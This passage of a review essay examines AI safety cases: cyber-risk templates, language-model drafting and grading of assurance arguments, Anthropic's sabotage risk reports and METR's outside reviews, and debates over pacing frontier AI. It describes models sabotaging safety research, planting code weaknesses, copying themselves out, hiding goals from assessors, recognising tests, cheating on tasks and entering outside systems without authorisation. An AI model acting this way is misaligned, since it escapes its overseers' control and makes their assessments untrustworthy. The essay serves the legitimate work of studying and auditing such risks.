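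Parts of the template are also out of date. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues thought it very unlikely that current models could deliberately underperform on a test. They suggested checking by training the model further on the task, since a model should not be able to keep hiding an ability through such training without a sudden jump in its capabilities. Two years later, in its guidelines for training runs, OpenAI tells staff to track whether a model detects that it is being tested and behaves differently. A developer who copied the 2024 reasoning into a safety case today would be relying on an assumption that the industry no longer makes.

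Goemans and colleagues word their top claim as "no unacceptable cyber risk" and give no numerical limit, because nobody can yet reliably connect test results to one and a number would suggest more rigour than exists. This is honest, but it also makes the claim harder to prove false, because two reviewers with the same evidence can disagree about what is acceptable without either being mistaken.

### The missing argument and the dispute over fixed standards

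Feakins and colleagues criticise the step about novel attacks for going straight from evidence to claim. The text accompanying the diagram partly fills the gap by explaining how monitoring, reassessment and withdrawal should follow one another, but it gives no reason to think staff would act quickly enough. Goemans and colleagues list slow detection as a defeater and leave it for a fuller safety case to resolve. A developer cannot withdraw a model that it has published for anyone to download.

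Barrett and colleagues' seven-day shutdown claim, with its seven doubtful components, was an attempt to write the missing argument. The original diagram shows all of this as one box with three documents beneath it, and that box looks no weaker than the boxes around it.

Feakins and colleagues criticised Clymer and colleagues over fixed standards, insisting that safety cases "are not templates which are thereafter hardened into rules". Goemans and colleagues do not propose turning templates into rules. But a template can become a rule without anyone deciding that it should, if reviewers come to expect it and developers find that departing from it brings extra questions.

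The two sides disagree less than this exchange suggests. Feakins and colleagues want AI to have something like the car industry's integrity levels, where a published standard sets how dependable a safety function must be for a given level of risk. They also hope to develop reusable argument patterns for language models. They object mainly to the content of existing templates, because most begin with a finished model.

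In their own worked example, they instead argue that the developer has controlled each of two dangers during development, at deployment and afterwards: a model that conceals its real aims, and a model that can help with weapons of mass destruction. This structure would require a developer to explain its choice of training data, which the cyber template does not require. The example uses evidence from published research and not from any one developer's system, so it is an illustration, and nobody has tested whether it leads to better decisions.

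### The case for templates

Few people are skilled at writing safety arguments. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' study said it takes considerable experience and is hard to learn because companies keep their real safety cases confidential. Four of the nine participants wanted the field to share more examples, patterns and guidance, and one safety analyst reported benefiting a lot from existing patterns. AI developers have even fewer experienced authors to learn from. A published template at least gives newcomers a list of claims that someone else thought necessary.

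Templates also help reviewers find the argument. *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) reports that the safety case for an air traffic control system can run to more than 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents. It says reviewers have to do "industrial archaeology" to uncover the reasoning, and warns that this can lead to superficial reviews that concentrate on presentation. If reviewers know where each claim will be, they can spend less time searching and more time checking whether the claims are true. If several developers use the same structure, reviewers can also compare their safety cases and ask why one company tested novices while another relied on two people's estimate.

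Publishing a template also lets outsiders correct it, whereas a fault in a private safety case may never get outside attention. Goemans and colleagues hoped that stating the reasoning would reveal exactly where people disagree, and it did. Barrett and colleagues expanded the weakest part, and Feakins and colleagues criticised it, without access to any company's confidential documents.

Sharing a template also spreads its faults. In the aircraft separation case, one bad inference appeared 15 times in nine pages, and one of the two reviewers soon stopped marking it. Little was lost, because he had already recorded the problem. With a template, the repetitions would be in different companies' documents, and a reviewer who had accepted an inference several times might stop checking it. This could well happen with the unsupported assumption that testers can underestimate a model in only two ways,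 because every developer who uses the template repeats it.

### Safety arguments drafted by language models

Language models are an obvious tool for filling in templates. In *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, NASA researchers Graydon and Lehman (2025) found 14 works on using language models for assurance arguments. Seven dealt with drafting arguments, six with finding defeaters (reasons to doubt an argument) and four with translating arguments into formal logic, with some overlap.

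Only eight of the 14 described any test of whether the idea worked. Some researchers asked a model about notation, such as how many elements a GSN diagram has, which can be looked up in a manual. Others checked whether a model could reproduce what people had written. In one such study, a model looked for defeaters to 58 statements in a safety argument for the Large Hadron Collider at CERN and fully identified more than half of those that people had found.

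Graydon and Lehman doubt that this result would carry over to real work. The examples were small and came from academic papers published before the models' training data ended, so the models may have been repeating what they had read. Scoring by resemblance also gives a model no credit for finding a serious objection that the human authors missed.

Published results on machine-drafted safety cases are mostly general judgments. Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026) report in *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters* that an earlier group found machine-written safety cases "relatively good" but not fit for certifying critical systems without human help. None of these researchers reports how often a drafted safety case contains a false claim that a competent reviewer misses, which is the figure a regulator would most want.

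### Defeaters found and graded by machine

Researchers have measured more about machine-found defeaters, although the main finding is about the people who judged them. Rohlinger and colleagues used 171 defeaters that a language model had produced for two real systems, a car's adaptive cruise control and the machinery that protects the collider at CERN. Two safety experts had given each defeater three scores from 0 to 2, for identifying what was wrong, locating the fault in the argument, and explaining why it mattered. A typical defeater was that the CERN argument relied entirely on one monitoring system to detect a dangerous loss of the particle beam. It scored 2 for identifying the problem, 2 for locating it, and 1 for explaining why it mattered.

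The experts often disagreed. Rohlinger and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for complete agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, and found values from −0.02 to 0.44. For the cruise control system, the experts gave different scores for "why" to 33 of 75 defeaters. They agreed on the other 56%, slightly less than the 57% expected by chance. The chance figure is so high partly because both experts gave most defeaters the top score, so kappa overstates their disagreement.

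Rohlinger and colleagues responded by training an automatic grader on the defeaters that the two experts had scored alike. Its F1 score averaged 0.84, where 1 means no errors. But defeaters on which two experts agree are probably easier to grade, so the grader may do worse on the disputed ones.

The grader's measures are a bigger concern. It counts a defeater as complete if the "what" and "why" fields contain text and the "where" field refers to part of the argument, which is close to box-ticking. It measures relevance by how similar the defeater's wording is to that of the safety case. An objection about a hazard that the safety case omits entirely could therefore score badly, even though authors and reviewers most need to hear such objections. A separate measure gives credit for novelty, which may partly offset this.

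Yu and colleagues went further and had language models review whole arguments. They gave four models four published cases for products such as an automated driving system, a car's lane-keeping system, a drug infusion pump and messaging software. Each model reviewed each case five times for every combination of three instruction styles and four review criteria, for a total of 960 reviews. One of the researchers then rated every review for how informative, coherent and useful it was.

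The best reviews were helpful. One model's review identified an unsupported claim that the pump could not overdose a patient, and suggested suitable tests. With step-by-step instructions, the models' average ratings for informativeness improved from between about 2.7 and 3.7 to between 1.1 and 2.1, on a scale from 1 (best) to 5 (worst).

All four models also referred to parts of an argument that did not exist, and some failed to list all the duplicated labels in a diagram, a check that ordinary software could do. When the models graded the same arguments, their grades agreed about as often as they would by chance (kappa values from −0.16 to 0.15). Yu and colleagues could not calculate how many real faults the models had missed, because there is no public set of safety cases in which experts have marked all the faults. They concluded that human reviewers are still necessary.

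The models in that study were released between May 2024 and May 2025, and current models are far more capable, so their error rates are probably lower. But nobody can measure how much AI reviewers have improved at finding good objections until experts agree on what counts as one.

### Whether templates leave more time for challenge

A developer who saves a month of drafting could spend it looking for flaws in the safety argument, or could release the model a month sooner. None of these studies shows which is more common, and the answer depends partly on where the value of a safety case comes from. Bloomfield (2025), in *People struggle to produce good assurance cases… would AI do any better?*, notes that people may produce a good safety case because of the struggle or despite it.

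Accounts from Cheng and colleagues' participants suggest that some of the struggle of writing a safety argument is useful, because engineers found their unsupported assumptions by trying to write the argument themselves. Templates and language models that remove the struggle could remove this benefit too. Graydon and Lehman raise the same concern about language models. They argue that the thinking is the hard part, and that automation makes it both harder to do well and more tempting to skip. Supervising a machine's draft is also a different task from writing one, and they know of no good evidence about how well people supervise such drafts.

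It seems safe to let a template supply the general point that a test score depends on the quality of the testing, or to let software check a diagram for duplicated labels. People still need to work out the parts specific to the model, such as why particular puzzles represent a particular attack and what else could go wrong with the product. A template that leaves these questions open frees time to challenge the argument, but one that suggests answers, or that a language model fills in before anyone has thought about the system, is likely to replace that challenge.

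Graydon and Lehman suggest giving human reviewers a checklist of defeaters, which would require fewer resources than having machines find them. Using it would differ from ticking off a developer's list of completed steps because each item would be a reason to doubt the argument. Language models could then add objections that are not on the list. Their mistakes do less harm in this role than in drafting, because a reviewer can dismiss a bad objection in a minute, whereas a false statement in a draft may survive to the final version, as the one about fire suppression did in the Nimrod safety case.

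Researchers could test much of this directly by planting known faults in safety cases, some written to a template and some not, and randomly assigning reviewers to them. If reviewers found a planted fault 40% of the time in safety cases written without a template and 55% of the time in templated ones, researchers would need about 170 reviewers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That assumes each reviewer looks for a single fault, and fewer reviewers would be needed if each looked for several. This experiment would be much larger than the one with 31 students, but a large AI company employs enough technical staff to run it. The same design would show whether reviewers miss more faults when they know that a language model wrote the draft.

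## Published developer safety arguments and the outside reviews of them

Since October 2025, Anthropic has published several long arguments about the danger from its own models, and METR has publicly reviewed parts of them. Together, the arguments and reviews are probably the fullest record of an AI developer making a safety argument while a critic looks for faults in it. The test was fairly easy because METR thought each time that a catastrophe from the models was unlikely, so the conclusion that suited Anthropic was probably also the right one.

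### The pilot report of 2025

The first of these documents was a trial run of the affirmative case about misalignment that Anthropic's policy would one day require. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) write in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that the company had never written a complete case of this kind and knew of none from other frontier developers. They called it a "risk report" because they wanted to describe the risk as it stood, and "safety case" might imply that they were arguing for a level of risk fixed in advance. As with the later Risk Reports, this meant that no finding could make the argument fail.

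The subject was sabotage, meaning misaligned actions that a model takes on its own and that "contribute significantly to later catastrophic outcomes". The report mainly covered Claude Opus 4, Anthropic's most capable model when drafting began, and concluded that the risk was very low but not completely negligible. Anthropic made three general claims:

- Opus 4 is unreliable at highly complex tasks, especially those that need more than tens of minutes of independent work.
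- On complex tasks, it cannot reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks, even when someone tells it to.
- It is unlikely to have dangerous goals that stay the same from one interaction to the next.

Anthropic did not think these claims were enough alone, so it also examined nine pathways by which sabotage could prepare the way for a catastrophe:

1. The model does safety research slightly badly across the board.
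2. It sabotages particular safety projects.
3. It plants hidden weaknesses in code to help future misaligned models.
4. It corrupts the training data of future models.
5. It leaks information in order to damage its developer.
6. It copies itself elsewhere and operates independently.
7. It runs inside the company for a long time without authorisation.
8. It sabotages research at other large AI developers.
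9. It sabotages decisions in major governments.

For each pathway, Anthropic listed the factors that reduced the risk and estimated how strong they were. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed with the conclusion about all nine pathways, but found that Anthropic had not explained why it considered the second and fourth, sabotaging safety research and corrupting training data, to be complicated. If either were simple, a model that fails at complex tasks might still manage it.

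METR called this a "significant" issue, meaning that it created real uncertainty about a claim without overturning the report's conclusion. METR raised two others. It thought Opus 4 could have misaligned goals without stating them in its written reasoning, so the absence of visible signs was weaker evidence than Anthropic supposed. It also thought the model might have learned to recognise tests, which would make good behaviour in them less reassuring. METR was less worried about both issues because Opus 4's abilities were limited.

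METR's minor criticisms show how closely it read the report. Anthropic had cited the model's vulnerability to malicious instructions as a sign that it was unreliable at complex tasks, but METR called this "barely any evidence". Anthropic had also cited trials in which auditors detected flaws that researchers had deliberately trained into a model. METR replied that those flaws were broad and easy to trigger, so the trials showed little about whether auditors would find a rare or subtle one. METR also wanted Anthropic to identify which evidence would have changed the conclusion if it had come out differently.

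### The answer that Anthropic corrected

Early in the review, METR gave Anthropic an "assurance checklist" of assumptions that its assessment would rely on. One item concerned the reasoning that the model writes out before it answers, which Anthropic relied on as evidence. If training rewards a model for reasoning that looks innocent, the reasoning becomes a poorer guide to what the model is doing. Anthropic answered that such training pressure was negligible.

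After METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised sections of the report. It later published information about the problem for Opus 4 and two newer models. Bowman and colleagues say that the drafting and the reviews led Anthropic to change how it trains its models, with the aim of making their written reasoning more faithful and easier to monitor. This is the best evidence in these documents that a safety argument affected the technology as well as the documentation.

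The checklist alone had produced a wrong answer, though nothing suggests that Anthropic meant to mislead anyone. METR knew that the argument depended on this answer and kept asking, which exposed the mistake. The checklist also deserves some credit, because it gave people who could look up the facts a precise question to answer.

An earlier draft of METR's review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the final version listed 9 minor and 3 significant ones. Some of the issues in the final version were new, so Anthropic had resolved more of the original ones than the totals suggest. The totals don't show whether it did so by finding better evidence, explaining itself more clearly or claiming less.

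### Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic said it would publish its sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 "shortly after the launch" and give some outside reviewers the redacted text. METR received the report on 11 February 2026 and sent Anthropic a draft review two weeks later. Anthropic returned a revised report on 3 March. By then the public had been using the model for weeks, so the review could improve the argument but had no influence on the decision to release.

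The argument now made four general claims. Anthropic's training methods were relatively unlikely to produce a model with dangerous and coherent misaligned goals. Its assessment of Opus 4.6 had found no evidence of such goals. The model was very unlikely to be able to hide them from that assessment. The model's limited abilities, together with security and monitoring, made ambitious harm very difficult.

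METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* agreed with the second claim but was uncertain about the third. That uncertainty makes the second claim less reassuring, because an assessment's results are good evidence about a model only if the model could not have deceived the assessors. METR expected that models could recognise many of the invented test scenarios, and it criticised Anthropic for not studying in depth how often this happened or how it affected behaviour.

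METR also knew of misbehaviour that the assessment had missed. It found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated on its tasks, compared with 5 for the previous model, though it used different procedures to detect cheating in the two models. Cheating on a programming task is very different from plotting a catastrophe, but Anthropic never specified how much or what kind of misbehaviour would count against its claim about dangerous goals, which made the claim hard to disprove.

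METR updated its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* after Anthropic revised the report. Neither version of the review found a critical issue, meaning one severe enough to make METR reject the main conclusion. The table compares the number of issues before and after each of the two reports was revised.

| Report | Version reviewed | Significant issues | Minor issues |
|---|---|---|---|
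| Pilot report | Earlier draft | 6 | 17 |
| Pilot report | Final version | 3 | 9 |
| Opus 4.6 report | 11 February 2026 | 8 | 15 |
| Opus 4.6 report | 3 March 2026 | 6 | 9 |

METR removed two significant issues. The first was that Anthropic had assumed dangerous goals would arise mainly from reinforcement learning, although other stages of training could also produce them. The second was that Anthropic had not made clear what abilities a model would need for sabotage. METR moved from "mostly agree" to "agree" on the claim about training methods. It remained uncertain whether the model could hide its goals, and it still complained that the report contained few falsifiable predictions.

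More significant issues remained in this report than in the pilot. This may be because the argument was weaker, METR had become stricter, or a more capable model's safety is harder to defend. Anthropic's main conclusion would have failed the Assurance 2.0 rule, under which an unresolved objection to one claim leaves the top claim unsupported too. METR instead made an overall judgement and agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. It admitted that it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

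METR dropped two objections because of explanations Anthropic gave it privately. The March version of the report still did not include those explanations, so other readers had to rely on METR's judgment that they were good. Anthropic also told METR that one of its sabotage experiments had methodological faults, and that the model was probably less capable than the published score suggested. METR became slightly less worried about that result, but slightly more inclined to expect undetected faults in the other experiments.

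### The survey of 16 employees

Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.6 could not automate the work of an entry-level researcher, and said it based this conclusion primarily on an internal survey. It reported that none of the 16 participants believed the model could become a drop-in replacement for such a researcher within three months, even with better supporting tools.

Three of them had first said it was likely, and two others had said it was already possible. After Anthropic followed up, all five changed their answers to no. Anthropic disclosed this in the system card, the document that accompanies the model's release, but left it out of the wording in the sabotage report. METR thought that this wording overstated the result and that the follow-up might have pressured the five into changing their minds.

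Following up with survey respondents can be reasonable, because people misread questions. But if Anthropic questioned only those whose answers were inconvenient, it would have found mistakes in one direction and missed any in the other. That would be the kind of confirmation bias Leveson warned about.

The result would have been weak even if all 16 had said no at the start. If 17% of Anthropic's technical staff had believed the model could do the job, a random sample of 16 would still have included none of them about 5% of the time (0.83^16 ≈ 0.05). The survey also measured only opinions of the model's ability, which could be wrong. METR considered the misleading wording a minor issue. It objected much more strongly to using a small survey as the main evidence of the model's limits, and it recommended more rigorous tests.

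Crossing the threshold would have required Anthropic to write a full affirmative case about misalignment, so the survey answers of 16 people largely determined whether it had to write one.

### A sound conclusion from an inadequate argument

METR gave its harshest verdict on one section of Anthropic's general Risk Report of February 2026. The section argued that there was very little risk of Opus 4.6, or a weaker model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. METR (2026) agreed with this conclusion but found the evidence presented inadequate to establish it.

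Reliance on staff opinion was again a weakness. METR thought that a survey of how employees used the model gave little evidence about overall risk, because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse and the questions were poorly framed. Earlier METR research had also shown that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic had counted one missing response as a no. Its argument also did not account for the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before fully automating it.

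METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on Anthropic's evidence alone. It agreed because of evidence that emerged after Opus 4.6 was released, including METR's own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated a major field. Anthropic planned changes to the report, but METR's updated *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* still found that the conclusion lacked adequate support.

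Under the traditional burden of proof, Anthropic would have had to improve its argument before releasing the model. Instead, some of the missing evidence came from the release. Learning this way is risky because people might discover that a model is dangerous only after it has done harm.

How much can be learned from a lack of reported problems also depends on how well the developer searched for them. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic describes four cases in which its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems while being tested for hacking ability. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but someone had misconfigured it. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 records but missed the fourth, which dated from January 2026 and involved an early version of Opus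 4.6.

Anthropic discovered that incident in August, when it was collecting records to share with METR and found a set that its search had overlooked. It then searched about 481 million records and found no other case as serious. The January incident happened in a test, not in public use, so it does not contradict what METR wrote in March. But METR and Anthropic had both judged the model without knowing about the incident, and it might have gone unnoticed for longer if Anthropic had not been preparing records for an outsider.

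### The August 2026 Risk Report

Anthropic published its next general Risk Report on 14 August 2026. The 186-page report covers the period up to 15 July and deals with misalignment, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. The misalignment section focuses on Claude Mythos 5 and a more capable unreleased model called Model 2. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), Anthropic's staff were already using Model 2 heavily.

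Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) makes eight claims about misalignment. It distinguishes "pervasive" misalignment, which would affect a model's behaviour generally, from "context-dependent" misalignment, which would appear only in certain situations.

| Claim | Subject | Anthropic's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The models have strong abilities to act covertly | Unlikely |
| 2 | Expected harm from misalignment that Anthropic knows about | Low |
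| 3 | The models have severe pervasive misalignment that Anthropic has not found | Very unlikely |
| 4 | Expected harm from severe context-dependent misalignment that it has not found | Low |
| 5 | Safeguards would prevent a catastrophe from known or context-dependent misalignment | Likely |
| 6 | Safeguards would prevent a catastrophe from undiscovered pervasive misalignment | Somewhat likely |
| 7 | Anthropic has considered the right threats | Sufficiently |
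| 8 | Risk from misalignment that somebody engineered on purpose | Low |

This structure is better than the cyber template's, in which each claim is simply true or false, because a reader can see that Anthropic has much less confidence in claim 6 than in claim 3. Claim 7 also responds to an old criticism of safety cases, that an orderly argument draws attention away from hazards it leaves out. It states that Anthropic's list of threats is good enough, which gives critics a specific claim to dispute.

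Anthropic supports claim 3 with four weaker judgements. It judges undiscovered pervasive misalignment "unlikely" based on its experience with earlier models, and reaches the same judgement from its assessment of the current ones. It judges such misalignment "somewhat unlikely" based on experiments with training processes designed to produce bad behaviour, and again based on a review of how it trained the current models. The four judgements together can support the stronger claim only if they do not share a weakness. For example, if the models behave well because they recognise tests, the assessment of the current models and the experience with earlier ones could both be misleading.

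Claims 3 and 6 also depend on each other. Suppose, for illustration, that "very unlikely" meant a 2% chance that the misalignment exists, and "somewhat likely" meant a 60% chance that safeguards would stop a catastrophe. If every misaligned model attempted a catastrophe, the chance of one occurring would be 2% × 40%, or 0.8%. The risk would be lower if most misaligned models attempted nothing so drastic. But a model that can conceal its misalignment from Anthropic's assessors might also be better than average at defeating safeguards, which would make 60% too high. Claim 6 matters most if claim 3 is wrong, yet Anthropic gives it less than a page, compared with about twelve for claim 3.

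Anthropic rated the overall risk from misalignment as "low", up from "very low" in February. SiliconANGLE reports that the company attributed the change to the recent cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic chose the higher rating even though it thought the evidence could still plausibly support "very low". In a report on an earlier model, Mythos Preview, it had already called the risk "very low, but higher than for previous models" and said that it needed to make faster progress on safeguards.

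The August report also corrected an earlier error. Anthropic uses automatic filters to stop its models from helping anyone make biological weapons, but the filters had not been running on a large body of contractors' conversations between May 2025 and April 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* treats this as the most serious disclosure in the report. Anthropic's February rating of the risk from weapons had therefore assumed more protection than existed, and the August report revised it. The Nimrod safety case contained a similar mistake, since it credited the aircraft with a fire suppression system it did not have. But Anthropic found and published its mistake, apparently before it led to any disaster.

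### Claude's review and METR's reviews

The August report includes Claude's review, about two pages long, of the misalignment assessment. An endorsement from Claude would be worth very little, because a misaligned model would have a reason to give one and a well-meaning model could share its developer's blind spots. Specific objections are more useful, since a person can check them whatever the model's motives. METR had earlier recommended that Anthropic use several language models for important reviews, along with human checks, so that one model's failings would matter less.

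Outside reviews of the August report took longer. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, praised Anthropic for voluntarily disclosing alarming information, but noted that the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have asked for an outside review and had not. METR's first review appeared on 20 October, 67 days after the report, and its second on 5 November.

The October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, without the supporting data. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, summarized it as questioning the methodology while affirming that the risk was low. METR had reached a similar verdict on the February section about automated research, accepting the conclusion but not the argument.

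METR had much better access for its November review, including extensive data that Anthropic has not published. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low. But it thought those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, which appears to be a doubling of the pace of AI progress. Anthropic had concluded that the models had not crossed it, though with less confidence than before.

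Both sides thought the risk was low, but this disagreement could still have practical consequences, because a doubling of the pace of progress can make a model "highly capable" under Anthropic's policy, which triggers stricter rules. METR published its doubts 113 days after the date they referred to and had no power to make Anthropic reconsider.

### How the argument changed between reports

The studies of templates raised the possibility that authors would reuse an argument without rethinking it. Anthropic has kept some parts of its argument from report to report and rewritten others. The Opus 4.6 report kept eight of the nine sabotage pathways, in almost the same words, and dropped the one about damaging leaks.

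The main claims changed more, as the following comparison shows.

| Question | Pilot report | Opus 4.6 report | August 2026 report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the model capable enough to do serious harm? | It is unreliable beyond tens of minutes of independent work | It has limits in opaque reasoning and long-term planning | It is unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly |
| Could it hide what it is doing? | Not reliably, on complex tasks | It is very unlikely to be able to hide its goals from the assessment | Hidden problems are a separate subject, divided into pervasive and context-dependent |
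| Does it have dangerous goals? | It is unlikely to have stable ones | Its training is unlikely to produce them, and the assessment found none | Severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely |
| What if the other claims are wrong? | Each pathway has its own mitigating factors | Security and monitoring limit the damage | Safeguards have separate claims, and one is only "somewhat likely" to hold |

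Most of this reflects real changes in the models. Anthropic could no longer argue that its models fail at tasks longer than tens of minutes once the models began completing them. A company merely filling in a template would probably have kept the old claim and looked for evidence to fit it.

The evidence changed less than the claims. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for February relied on experience with earlier models, an analysis of training incentives, the difficulty of deliberately producing a subtly misaligned model, and an alignment assessment. The August report uses the same four kinds of evidence to support claim 3. Reusing good kinds of evidence is fine, but METR had been criticising the alignment assessment for almost a year because models might recognise its tests. Anthropic now lists this possibility among the limitations of its argument, which is more honest than omitting it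 but does not resolve the doubt.

Anthropic's pilot report stated that its conclusion depended on no other major AI developer using Claude on a large scale, since the safeguards there might be weaker. The Opus 4.6 report left out this condition. METR asked for it in February, but the March version still did not include it. A missing assumption is easy to overlook when a developer revises a familiar document, because nothing in the new text looks wrong.

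Anthropic was also slow to act on some of the advice it received. In October 2025, METR recommended developing tests that could set an upper limit on the abilities of much more capable models. Four months later, Anthropic relied mainly on the survey of 16 employees for that purpose.

### Access, redactions and METR's independence

METR's access to Anthropic's evidence has varied a great deal.

| Subject of the review | Main evidence METR had beyond the public report | METR's verdict |
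|---|---|---|
| Pilot report (October 2025) | Full text, Anthropic's internal review, checklist answers, an employee interview | Agreed that the risk was very low |
| Opus 4.6 sabotage report (March 2026) | Full text, a draft internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions | Agreed, but uncertain about one of the four claims |
| Automated research, February Risk Report (May 2026) | Additional private materials | Agreed, but found the argument inadequate |
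| Misalignment, August Risk Report (October 2026) | Internal version of the report only | Accepted that the risk was low, but questioned the methodology |
| Automated research, August Risk Report (November 2026) | Full text and extensive private data | Agreed, but thought the warning threshold had plausibly been crossed |

METR had good access but still could not check everything. For the pilot, it wanted to interview employees who had not seen the company's checklist answers, in case those answers were misleading. It was able to interview only one, and noticed no substantial inconsistencies. It could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing had gone into Opus 4 than into an earlier model, a difference that affected how capable Opus 4 was likely to be.

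Anthropic asked METR to comment on its redactions as well as its argument. The redactions in the pilot report were small and marked in place, so readers knew which passages were incomplete. METR thought they were justified, and persuaded Anthropic to describe some of the hidden information about the models' relative capabilities in general terms. On balance, METR accepted all five redactions in the Opus 4.6 report, but thought Anthropic could have published part of one passage with little downside.

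Anthropic could also veto publication of METR's review of the Opus 4.6 report, and METR reworded one minor issue so that it revealed less about the model's training. Anthropic had the same right over the October 2026 review. Jurkovic and colleagues made small changes in response to Anthropic's comments, but say that Anthropic redacted nothing and that their conclusions did not change.

A company's power to veto a review can distort the public record even if it is never used, because reviewers may soften their criticism to avoid a veto. Readers also cannot know how many reviews went unpublished. Anthropic reduced that problem by letting METR say publicly that it was reviewing the Opus 4.6 report, so people would have noticed if no review had followed. METR wanted the company to be able to redact only sensitive information, and the terms of the November review came much closer to that. Anthropic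 could redact private information, but METR could disclose whether there were redactions and whether they affected the findings.

Some critics think better terms cannot solve the problem. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators such as METR ongoing access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, replied that METR is too close to the company, has too few staff, and could lose any authority it has if Anthropic chose to take it away. METR discloses that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that its shared research centre also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

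METR's conduct is some evidence that it doesn't simply approve what Anthropic writes. It called one argument inadequate, publicised the changed survey answers and disputed Anthropic's judgement about the warning threshold. But it has never rejected a main conclusion about the level of risk. This may be because the conclusions were right, and readers will not know whether METR would reject one under pressure until it reviews a model that it considers dangerous. METR's lack of authority is the more serious objection, because even if it were completely independent, it could only publish its criticism and hope that Anthropic acted on it.

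### Other developers and the incidents of August 2026

METR has also tried writing assessments of companies itself. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* was a pilot study of the misalignment risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all of which took part. METR states that, except where noted, the companies withheld nothing from readers that was important to the report's conclusions.

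This arrangement has advantages over asking each company to write its own argument, because METR has no product to sell and can examine several companies over the same period. But the assessment covers one type of risk over four weeks and depends on the companies' cooperation. It also does not show whether Google DeepMind or OpenAI can defend their own decisions in writing, the ability a safety case requirement is supposed to develop. OpenAI's guidelines for training runs, published six months later, require its teams to write such defenses internally.

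By August 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had both disclosed that their models had entered outside systems during cyber tests. OpenAI responded by pausing its largest planned reinforcement learning run. Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low" and published a report whose conclusions supported continuing without a pause.

The different responses do not prove that either company reasoned better. OpenAI's incident may have been more serious, or its containment weaker, and Anthropic's models had been told that they were in a simulation. The two companies were also answering different questions. OpenAI had to decide whether one training run was safe to continue after a failure of containment. Anthropic was estimating the total risk from its models, and a single incident can have little effect on such an estimate even if it exposes a serious fault in the safeguards. Anthropic's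 policy also did not require it to stop anything because of the new rating.

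## Expert forecasts and disagreement about making AI progress conditional on safety cases

In late July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter about "pacing the frontier", meaning deliberately controlling how fast AI advances. They asked the US government to support international work on the tools to do this. White reports in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that major developers backed a similar call from Amodei in September. Neither call settled how to decide when to slow down. One popular proposal is to make a company stop whenever its safety case fails.

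### A halt until the argument convinces

Westover (2026) opposes this proposal but describes it most clearly, in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, an article for the forecasting group AI Futures Project. Before deploying a model, a company would have to convince outside auditors that the model will not cause harm or escape human control. If the auditors were not convinced, the company would have to halt development until it had addressed their concerns.

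Other versions differ in what the auditors judge. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggests that independent assessors estimate the risk each company creates and that the government set a limit, for example a risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster below 1% per month.

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined legislation that would require a risk assessment whenever a company starts training a new frontier model or using one internally. The legislation would also let the government block training or release if a model posed "an unacceptable risk to the public" (quoted in Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*).

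The wording affects who bears the burden of proof. In Westover's version, a company with an inconclusive argument has to stop. In Amodei's, the government apparently has to conclude that the risk is unacceptable, so the same company might be free to continue.

In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) would call all of these "safety gates", because a company has to meet a safety standard before going further. He distinguishes them from limits on inputs, such as computing power, and from speed limits on how much progress a company may make at a time. He would use all three in sequence.

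### Greenblatt's forecast

In January 2025, Ryan Greenblatt estimated a less than 20% chance that AI companies would succeed in making "high-assurance" safety cases, by which he meant structured, auditable arguments that the risk is very low. He suggested a limit of a 0.25% chance of existential catastrophe over a company's whole lifetime.

The forecast applies only if a company builds and uses, within four years, an AI system that outperforms top human experts at virtually all work that people can do remotely. Success would also require adequate safety cases for every earlier model that could plausibly pose an existential risk. Greenblatt separately predicted that no company was likely to refrain from building such a system just because it could not make a safety case for it.

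One of his two main reasons was security. A company would have to protect the model from theft by the world's most capable state hackers, and he thought no company was likely to manage this in four years, particularly without crippling its productivity.

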